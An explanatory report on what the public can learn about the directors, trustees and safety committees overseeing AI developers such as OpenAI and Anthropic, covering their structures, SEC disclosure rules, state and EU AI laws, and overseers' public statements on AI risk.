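# What the public is told about the people who oversee AI companies: their views, expertise and conflicts of interest

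## Who oversees an AI developer, and what could the public know about them?

AI developers are companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Others are Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, and SpaceX (which owns xAI). Here, "overseer" means anyone with a formal role in checking what these companies do, including directors, trustees, members of safety committees, board observers, government officials, and the outside evaluators and auditors who test models or inspect procedures.

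Overseers' decisions affect people who are neither shareholders nor customers. An overseer may have to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release when the company would earn a great deal by releasing it. In a 2023 explanation of its structure, Anthropic listed national security risks, large-scale economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity" among the harms that AI could cause to people who have no contract with the company. Those people have an interest in knowing what the overseers think about such risks, whether they are competent to judge them, and whether they stand to gain from a particular decision.

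### What each kind of overseer can do

A corporation's board of directors chooses and supervises the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Directors often receive part of their pay in shares, so nearly all the pressure on them is to serve the shareholders' financial interest. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Directors of these companies have more latitude, but the public has no vote and no right to sue.

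A nonprofit parent or a trust can sit above the board. Its main power is to appoint and remove some or all of the directors, and it leaves them to run the company. For example, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained that Anthropic's trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and would have to act through the directors it elects.

A safety committee is a small group of directors with a narrower subject than the full board's. Its authority may be limited to giving advice or extend to stopping a product. A board observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but has no vote, and so can influence the board only by persuasion.

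Outside evaluators have no seat on the developer's board. Unless a law provides otherwise, they test a model on whatever terms the developer agrees to, and the developer can later weaken those terms. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) compared two OpenAI policies. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI committed to working with third parties on evaluations. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to comply with Californian and European rules, it said only that it "may solicit and obtain input". An evaluator's findings can embarrass a company or alert an official, but they do not by themselves halt a release. Officials get their power from statutes, which differ in how much they grant.

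### Anthropic: a trust and a founders' share

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. It elects and removes directors through a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to the company's profits.

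The other three seats belong in practice to the founders. The seven co-founders hold, through an entity named Founder LLC, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of those three directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* described, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot direct it alone. The ordinary shares that investors can buy carry the remaining 49.9% between them. (Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements.)

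Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023. Since then, the trustees have had the power to choose their own successors, for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft these terms, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding plainly unreasonable expense. As a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

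In October 2026 the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined the trust, whose other members are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which left one of the five seats empty. The trust advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risk, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* noted.

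None of this settles who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus (the disclosure document for the share offering) that explicitly required management to defer to the board on that question.

### OpenAI: two boards with mostly the same members

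A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes and sells OpenAI's models. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company, but its control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. The campaigners Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole 26% and still choose the company's board.

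The arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and each agreed not to object only after OpenAI had accepted conditions. The fullest text is a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025); the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) has a shorter list that largely matches it. The main conditions on the boards are these:

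- The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
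- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that its directors regularly receive.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and the company's board itself judges whether a relationship or interest could compromise a director.
- Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the chair must serve on the Foundation's board alone.

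Zico Kolter has chaired the committee throughout. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, became a director of the Foundation and a member of the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His arrival appears to meet the last condition in Delaware's version. California's version calls for a "current" director of the nonprofit, which, read strictly, might exclude somebody who joined eleven months later.

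Kolter and Christiano therefore have no vote on the company's board, but they sit on the committee that can stop its products. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the boards shortly before Christiano's appointment, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both in the summer. So when the Foundation appoints the company's directors, its own directors are largely appointing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". As a modest remedy, OpenAI must give them annual training on the duties they owe to each board.

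Normally, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right", in the memorandum's words, over the company's actions on safety and security. The scope of that right depends on the contract's wording, and by September 2026 OpenAI had not told the public how it interprets "safety and security".

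Other large developers are closer to the ordinary pattern. Shareholders elect the directors of Alphabet and Meta. Shares that carry ten votes each give founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin a majority of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg a majority at Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, SpaceX concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, when it sold shares to the public.

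### Views, expertise and conflicts of interest

People often confuse an overseer's views, expertise and conflicts of interest. Views on AI risk are the person's opinions on the questions they have to judge, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how much delay would be worth accepting to avoid one. Expertise is what the person is competent to judge. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal interest that could impair the person's judgement in the role.

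Suppose a developer appoints a director named Maria Lund, who spent twenty years running nuclear power stations. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that humans will permanently lose control of AI by 2050. Her husband owns a large stake in a firm that rents data centres to the developer.

A reader of her official biography can learn that she understands safety procedures in a dangerous industry and probably cannot assess a machine-learning experiment without help. The reader cannot tell whether she is cautious about AI, because a career of operating hazardous machinery without an accident could have made her cautious or persuaded her that good engineers can manage anything. The biography also won't list her husband's investments.

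Someone who sees only her entry in the register of interests learns about the data centres, and has reason to fear that she would favour fast growth. But this is no evidence of whether she can follow a technical briefing or of what she believes, since a person can profit from a technology and still be badly frightened of it. Someone who only hears her give the one-in-ten figure in an interview learns her opinion, but not how well she can support it or what her household would lose if the company slowed down.

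The remedies also differ. Her husband can sell the stake, or she can stay out of decisions about data centres. The board can make up for the gap in her knowledge with a technical adviser or a colleague who has the training. There is no such remedy for an opinion, and probably no one should want one, because a safety committee with no opinions about AI risk would be made up of people who had not thought about it. But others can take an overseer's opinion into account when they choose her or read her decisions.

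The OpenAI Foundation touched on expertise, views and conflicts of interest when it introduced Christiano. It described his career, mentioned that he takes the possibility of catastrophic risk seriously, and said that in his other post, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Christiano also gave his view of the danger in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

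### Telling the public and telling somebody else

Overseers can tell a company a great deal about themselves that the public never hears. Before Anthropic named its first trustees, its board spent a year searching for and interviewing candidates, looking for, among other qualities, a deep understanding of AI's risks. The board presumably learned the candidates' views, but the announcement gave only the five trustees' names and job titles.

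OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General draws the same line between what the official receives and what everyone can read.

| What OpenAI must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| The OpenAI Charter, with the principles for carrying out the mission | The public |
| A report on progress toward the mission, at least once a year | The public |
| The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right | The Attorney General |
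| Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The Attorney General |
| At least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of mission | The Attorney General |
| Meetings with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee (twice a year) and with senior members of the company (quarterly) | The Attorney General |

OpenAI must also have conflict of interest policies, but the agreement does not require it to publish them, to name the directors the board considers independent, or to report what any director thinks about AI risk.

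There are good reasons for private disclosure. A regulator can ask follow-up questions, and a candidate may be franker in an interview than in a press release. An appointing body can also choose somebody else if it is concerned by what it hears. But how well private disclosure protects the public depends on who receives it. If a director who sits on both of OpenAI's boards reports a conflict to the Foundation, most of the people who hear about it are her colleagues at the company.

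### Reliance on a few people

Frazier described the choice of Anthropic's trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". OpenAI's history suggests why character matters so much. Its board had clear legal power to dismiss Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. But four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

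*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes from the episode that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from profit-seeking shareholders but left them exposed to staff and business partners who also hold a stake in future profits. If that is right, the value of an overseer's formal authority depends largely on their willingness to use it against people the company relies on, and outsiders cannot judge that willingness from an organisation chart.

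Outsiders have little other information about a company while it is private. Aprill complained that private companies have to publish so little that nobody can easily tell how well they are governed. Anthropic voluntarily published an outline of its trust in 2023, but the public learned the details of the founders' control through the share offering that ended with its listing on 19 November 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI was still private when it added the two bankers, with a listing possible in 2027.

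The lack of information makes even basic disputes hard to settle. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that his committee twice formally requested the delay of a model and met no pushback, and that its requests for more data delayed others. This shows the committee using its power, which counts against the strongest form of Weissman's claim. But the evidence came out only through a lawsuit, and when Not For Private Gain reviewed the record in September 2026, details of when and why the committee had acted were still missing.

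## What does the law require companies to disclose about their directors?

An American company has to tell the public very little about its directors until it offers shares to the public. It must then follow Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) list of mostly non-financial facts that investors must receive. Each numbered "item" in the list covers one subject. The company discloses some of these facts in its prospectus and others later, in its annual report or in the proxy statement that shareholders receive before they vote on directors.

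Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, brought the company under these rules. The SEC relaxes some of them for smaller and newer companies, but Anthropic didn't tick the box for either category on the cover page. OpenAI is still private, so the rules don't apply to it.

### Item 401: experience and qualifications

Item 401, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.400 — Management and Certain Security Holders*, requires a company to disclose each director's age, term of office, main jobs over the past five years, and any directorships at other public companies. The company must disclose family relationships between directors and executives as far as first cousins, so Anthropic has to tell investors that its chief executive and its president are brother and sister. It must also disclose bankruptcies, criminal convictions and securities violations from the past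 ten years if they bear on a person's ability or integrity, and describe any arrangement under which someone else selected the director.

Since a 2009 amendment, the company has also had to "briefly discuss the specific experience, qualifications, attributes or skills" that led it to conclude that each person should serve as a director, in light of its business and structure. PwC's *Section 116. Item 401 — Directors, Executive Officers, Promoters and Control Persons* reports the SEC staff's position that each director needs a separate explanation, even if several are all, for example, current or former chief executives.

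This requirement covers expertise only loosely, because the board decides which skills matter. A developer could justify a director by her experience of running large companies without saying whether she understands how AI models are tested. Even if none of its directors understood this, it would not have to say so. The word "attributes" is broad enough to include caution about AI, so a board could, but need not, explain that it chose somebody partly for her opinions.

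Item 401 also covers only directors, executives and a few other people close to the business. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of Anthropic's board but don't sit on it, so the item doesn't require their biographies. The prospectus describes them as a group on its opening pages, where it says the trust is "intended to operate" as a body of financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. This describes Anthropic's aim, and an investor can't use it to check whether any particular trustee fits that description.

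If OpenAI listed its shares with its present structure, the same limit would apply to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who serve on the Safety and Security Committee but are not directors of the company. OpenAI would have to give investors a career history for each banker on its board, but not for the chair of that committee, even though the committee can halt a release.

### Item 404: deals with directors

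Item 404 requires a company to disclose any transaction of more than $120,000 in which it takes part and a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons are directors, candidates for the board, executives, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and the immediate families of these people. The company must name the person, explain the interest and estimate its value in dollars. An annual disclosure covers the period since the start of the last financial year, and a prospectus also covers the two years before that. The company must also describe how it reviews and approves related-party transactions.

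The threshold is very low for a company the size of Anthropic, but the exceptions are generous. An interest doesn't count as material if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, from an equity stake of less than 10% (counting the stakes of all other related persons), or from both. Companies also don't have to disclose transactions whose prices were set by competitive bids.

The husband of Maria Lund, the invented director discussed earlier, owns part of a firm that rents data centres to the developer. Suppose the firm is worth $20 billion, he owns 8% of it, and the developer pays it $500 million a year. His stake is worth $1.6 billion, but if he has no job at the firm and no other related person owns shares in it, Item 404 does not require the developer to disclose any of this. If he owned 12%, the exception would no longer apply, and the developer would have to decide whether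 his interest was material, which it almost certainly would be.

The item is also limited to the company's own transactions, so the company doesn't have to report a director's shares in a rival developer, or in a chipmaker whose profits depend on the whole industry growing quickly. Item 403 does require the company to list directors' holdings in the company itself. Financial Express, citing Anthropic's amended prospectus, reported that the seven co-founders each held between about 241 million and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September, including some options.

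### Item 407: independence and risk oversight

eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* requires a company to identify its independent directors, and a listed company must use a definition of independence that complies with its stock exchange's rules. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, excludes anyone the company has employed in the past three years, or paid more than $120,000 in a twelve-month period during those years for something other than serving on the board. Nasdaq has several more such tests, and the board must also decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement. Owning shares in the company does not by itself disqualify anyone, so an independent director of an AI developer can be someone whose fortune depends on the developer's growth.

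When a board finds that a director is independent, the company must describe "by specific category or type" any relationships the board considered that were not already disclosed under Item 404. If Lund's board weighed the data-centre stake and still judged her independent, investors would learn that it had considered a family member's interest in a supplier, but not necessarily the supplier's name or the size of the stake.

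The company must also describe how it finds directors. If its nominating committee believes that at least one director needs a particular skill, the company must tell investors which skill. For example, it would have to disclose that the committee thought someone on the board must understand machine learning, but it would have nothing to report if the committee had never considered the question.

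The same part of the item requires the company to state whether, and how, the committee considers diversity when it identifies candidates. The SEC left "diversity" undefined in 2009 and observed that some companies might take it to include differences of viewpoint. This is the closest Regulation S-K comes to covering directors' opinions. Even if a company sought a range of viewpoints, it would be describing a policy for the whole board, and readers could not tell from that what a particular director thinks.

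Finally, the company must disclose the extent of the board's role in overseeing risk, including how it carries out that role. This disclosure belongs in the proxy statement, so a fuller account of Anthropic's arrangements may come with its first annual meeting. A developer could use it to explain who reviews a dangerous model and what they can stop, but general wording about regular reports from management would probably also satisfy the rule. Item 407 requires a company to name the members of its audit, nominating and compensation committees and give the number of meetings each held, but has no equivalent requirement for a safety committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL.

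Companies don't have to disclose their directors' views, and this matters more at a public benefit corporation than elsewhere. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of traditional corporations must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, a limit that does not apply to directors of public benefit corporations (Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). Investors in a traditional corporation therefore know what goal its directors must pursue, even if the directors disagree about how to pursue it. At Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, two directors with the same career and no conflicts of interest could lawfully strike very different balances between revenue and safety. Regulation S-K, which was designed for traditional corporations, gives investors no way to tell those two directors apart.

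### Financial experts and cybersecurity experts

Financial expertise is the one kind of expertise that every public company must specifically address. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 407 required the SEC to make companies disclose whether they have a financial expert on the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the accounts. A company without one must explain why.

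The SEC put the rule in Item 407. The board decides who qualifies, but the expert must have five things:

- an understanding of accounting principles and financial statements;
- the ability to assess how those principles apply to estimates, accruals and reserves;
- experience with financial statements about as complex as the company's own, or of supervising people who do such work;
- an understanding of internal controls over financial reporting;
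- an understanding of what audit committees do.

The expert may have acquired these attributes by working as an accountant or finance chief, actively supervising someone in such a role, assessing companies' accounts, or gaining other relevant experience. A former chief executive may therefore qualify without having done accounting work. The company must name at least one expert and state whether that person is independent. The SEC provided that the label adds nothing to a director's legal duties or liability, so that it would not deter candidates. Companies must make this disclosure only in the annual report, so Anthropic did not have to make it at the time of its offering.

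The SEC's rule makes it awkward for a company not to have a financial expert, but does not require one. Nasdaq separately requires at least one member of the audit committee to have a background in finance or something comparable.

In March 2022 the SEC proposed a similar disclosure for cybersecurity. Companies would have had to name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise, for example by listing past jobs, degrees or certificates. As with financial experts, being named would not have increased a director's liability. Unlike the financial-expert rule, the proposal did not require a company with no such director to explain why. Opponents still expected it to put companies under pressure from investors to appoint one. They argued that too few people were qualified, and that boards would give up members with broader experience to make room for them.

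The SEC dropped its proposal to make companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise in July 2023, when it adopted the rest of its cybersecurity rules. It said it had been persuaded that managers largely design and run a company's defences, and that directors with broad skills in risk management and strategy can often oversee technical matters without being specialists. It also expected that companies which considered board expertise essential would disclose it anyway. The final rules do require a company to describe how its board oversees cybersecurity risk and what relevant expertise the managers who handle that risk have.

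Part of the SEC's reasoning also applies to AI. Directors can hire technical advisers, and a board of specialists might be poor at its other work. But the SEC was considering cybersecurity, where directors and managers have broadly the same aim because no company wants to be hacked. A safety committee at an AI developer may have to stop a release that management wants. Relying on management's account of the technical evidence is then risky, so the committee needs someone who can tell when that account is wrong.

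A rule for AI experts would also be harder to write. The definition of a financial expert rests on generally accepted accounting principles, which courts and auditors have applied for decades. AI safety has no comparable settled standards, so boards would have a lot of freedom to decide who counted as an expert.

### How Anthropic used the controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend candidates for the board. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors, on the reasoning that that holder can pick the directors anyway. Controlled companies are also exempt from the rule that most directors must be independent and the rules on who sets executives' pay, but not from the rules on audit committees.

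Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over its board. KSL reported that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She is Anthropic's president, a co-founder, the chair of its board and the sister of its chief executive, so she could not count as independent under Nasdaq's definition.

It is odd that an exemption based on the power of trustees with no financial stake allowed an executive with a very large stake to join the committee that considers candidates. The effect may be modest, because the trust can still elect whomever it likes to its own seats. The committee's work probably matters more for the other three seats, where the founders already control the vote.

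Item 407 requires a company that relies on such an exemption to disclose which one and explain why it applies. The buyers of Anthropic's shares could consider the company's use of an exemption when deciding whether to invest, but they could not change it because they hold a minority of the votes.

### Changes proposed in 2026

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to cut back what public companies have to disclose. By late November 2026 none of the year's main proposals had become final, so the requirements described above still applied.

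In May the SEC proposed to simplify the categories into which it sorts companies. Smaller companies now follow a stricter version of Item 404, which has a lower dollar threshold and covers a longer period. Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the proposal would end that. On 13 November the SEC released *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which is mostly about pay but would also amend Item 404. According to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), companies would have to give detailed pay figures only for the chief executive and the finance chief, and the threshold for reporting an executive's perks would rise from $10,000 to $150,000. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) predicts that, if the SEC adopts the proposal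 in 2027, most companies will first apply it in 2029.

The next stage could matter more for directors because, as Holland & Knight reported, it will cover Regulation S-K's business, risk and governance requirements. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda has already suggested raising the $120,000 threshold, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. Haynes Boone's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure* summarises remarks in which he also raised the possibility of replacing the present approach with "a more principles-based approach to materiality".

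For an ordinary company, a higher threshold would mostly remove trivial disclosures. But a materiality test could work badly for the largest AI developers, depending on how the SEC worded it. Before its listing, Anthropic had an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. A $50 million contract with a director's family business might look immaterial to investors in a company that size, but it could easily affect the director's judgement.

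According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), Atkins also wants the SEC to stop setting governance standards and leave them to the states. The law firm doubted that the reforms would outlast the current administration.

### Private companies and charities

A private company that raises money from investors usually files a short notice called Form D with the SEC. The form gives the names and addresses of the company's directors and executives, but not their biographies or conflicts of interest. Delaware corporations also list their directors in an annual report to the state. A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose, but the law doesn't require it to show the report to anyone else.

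The public can learn a little more about OpenAI because a charity controls it. Most large American charities file a Form 990 with the tax authorities each year, and anyone can read it. On the form, the OpenAI Foundation has to list all its directors, with the hours they work and what they receive from the charity and from related organisations. It must also state whether it has a written conflict of interest policy, whether directors have to disclose their interests every year, and how it enforces the policy. Schedule L of the form covers loans, grants and business dealings between the charity and its insiders. The charity must report business dealings if, for example, payments to an insider's firm exceed $100,000 in the year.

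Form 990 suits a charity that runs its own operations better than one that controls a huge company. Schedule L covers the charity's own dealings, but a data-centre or chip contract would normally be with OpenAI Group PBC. Directors' dealings with the company affect whether they count as independent on the form. But the Foundation reports only the number of independent directors, so a reader may learn that one director is not independent without learning which one or why. The form also has no place for a director's qualifications.

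Form 990 is also slow to appear. A charity that reports by calendar year must file its 2026 form, the first that could list Christiano, by May 2027, or by November with an extension. Anthropic's trust is not this kind of charity, so there is no Form 990 for its trustees.

### Laws and agreements written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require AI developers to tell the public anything about their directors. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it, but need not name anyone. Developers must also give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns, and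 must normally update their officers and directors on those concerns every quarter.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's SB 53, which imposes a general duty to describe internal governance. Neither state requires a developer to publish its directors' expertise, their opinions about AI risk or their outside investments.

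The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail about who is responsible for what. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks at board level, for example to a risk committee, or to a suitable independent body. They also agree to assign responsibility for managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking it internally, and to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power. The developer has to describe how it has assigned these responsibilities in a document for the EU's AI Office, but needs to publish only a summary, and only if this would help to assess or reduce the risks. The chapter includes standards of expertise for the teams that test models but not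 for the directors who receive the results.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could put all three in place without telling the public what the committee's members know about AI, what they think of its dangers or what they own.

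These texts all focus on procedures, perhaps because a regulator can more easily check whether a company has followed a procedure than whether a director's judgement is sound. Some proposals to extend securities law also focus on procedures. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang called for AI safety rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's approach to internal controls, with continuous oversight, regular assessments by independent auditors and regulatory scrutiny of material weaknesses. Her list does not include the Act's requirement that companies tell investors whether anyone on the relevant committee is an expert.

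| Rule | Who is covered | Views on AI risk | Expertise | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 401 | Directors and executives of public companies | None | Recent career, and why each director should serve | Family ties, other directorships, arrangements for selecting a director |
| Item 404 | Directors, executives, large shareholders and their families | None | None | Deals above $120,000, with exceptions that include stakes below 10% |
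| Item 407 | Boards of public companies | At most, whether the company seeks a range of viewpoints | Any skills that the nominating committee considers necessary | Who is independent, which relationships the board considered, any exemption used |
| Financial-expert rule (part of Item 407) | Audit committees of public companies | None | The name of an expert, or the reason for having none | Whether the expert is independent |
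| Form 990 | Directors of charities, including the OpenAI Foundation | None | None | Pay, number of independent directors, some dealings with the charity |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large AI developers | None | None for individual directors | None for individual directors |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers that sign it | None | Standards for testing teams, none for directors | None for individual directors |
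| White House accord | Six companies | None in the reported terms | None in the reported terms | None in the reported terms |

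## What have overseers said in public about AI risk?

No rule requires directors to say what they think about AI risk, so the public depends on what they volunteer. Two of OpenAI's overseers have said a lot. Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023, co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Altman tried to remove her from the board. Paul Christiano said in September 2026, as he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, that the whole industry was failing to reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.

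### Helen Toner's paper

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University think tank where Toner worked, published "Decoding Intentions" in October 2023. Toner wrote it with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, and much of it deals with states and their armed forces. Its answer is the costly signal, a statement or action that the sender suffers for if they turn out not to mean it. For example, a government that announces a policy publicly will be embarrassed if it backs down. A company that delays a product to test it gives up revenue it may never recover.

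One of the case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, a long account of the model's risks and of how the company had tested it. The paper treated this as a real attempt to signal caution. But ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had set off a race among competitors, which the paper argued had overshadowed the signal. Anthropic, meanwhile, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. The paper judged that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

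This was mild criticism by academic standards, but Toner was one of six members of OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her and told colleagues that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic analysis. Altman then tried to have her removed from the board, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

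Altman had a point, because a regulator or a rival can quote a director's criticism as if it were an admission. But OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a charity's mission, and a board that removes members for publishing mild criticism discourages the others from speaking up.

The board fired Altman a few weeks after the paper appeared, but later accounts describe the paper as a smaller factor than that timing suggested. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when the dispute over the paper began. She said the dispute mattered because he lied to other directors to try to push her out, which further damaged their trust in him. A person familiar with Altman's side told The New Yorker that he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board.

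Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the six, testified in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025. He had voted to dismiss Altman, yet he said he had found the paper an odd thing for a director to write and close to inappropriate. He also said he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, similarly wrote that the board pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception in a tense call after the firing.

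A law firm's review reached a similar conclusion. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require the board to remove him. OpenAI had an interest in reporting that safety was not the cause, but Toner's and Sutskever's accounts also focus on honesty.

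Many outsiders had assumed otherwise. Five days after the dismissal, Semafor's *What we've learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023) reported that people thought the board's reasons were related to its fears about AI, and described the board as "stacked with serious believers in AI risk". The directors had said very little about why they acted, so people inferred the reasons from what they knew of the directors' opinions. Knowing an overseer's opinions can therefore mislead people if she doesn't also explain her decisions.

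### How much does a signature reveal?

Directors can also state a view on AI risk with little effort by signing a public statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Dario Amodei, who are both chief executives and directors of their companies, signed it. So did Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind but is not a director of its parent, Alphabet.

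The statement gives no probability or date and commits nobody to any action. Altman had long said that he took the risk seriously, but six months later some of the people most worried about AI told Semafor they feared this was mainly talk.

Signing a general statement about AI risk is weak evidence that the signer is worried, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of the 200 candidates for a seat on a safety committee are seriously worried about severe AI risk. All 200 are offered a general statement, and 90 of the worried candidates sign it. So do 60 of the unworried ones, who see no harm in it or want to look responsible. Since 90 of the 150 signers are worried, seeing a candidate's signature should raise the estimated chance that she is worried from 50% to only 60%.

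Now suppose that 40 of the worried candidates, but only 5 of the unworried ones, would publish a criticism of the developer that could lose them the seat. Of the 45 critics, 40 are worried, so publication should raise our belief that a candidate is worried from 50% to 89%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely worried candidates are to act than unworried ones. They are one and a half times as likely to sign the statement and eight times as likely to publish the criticism.

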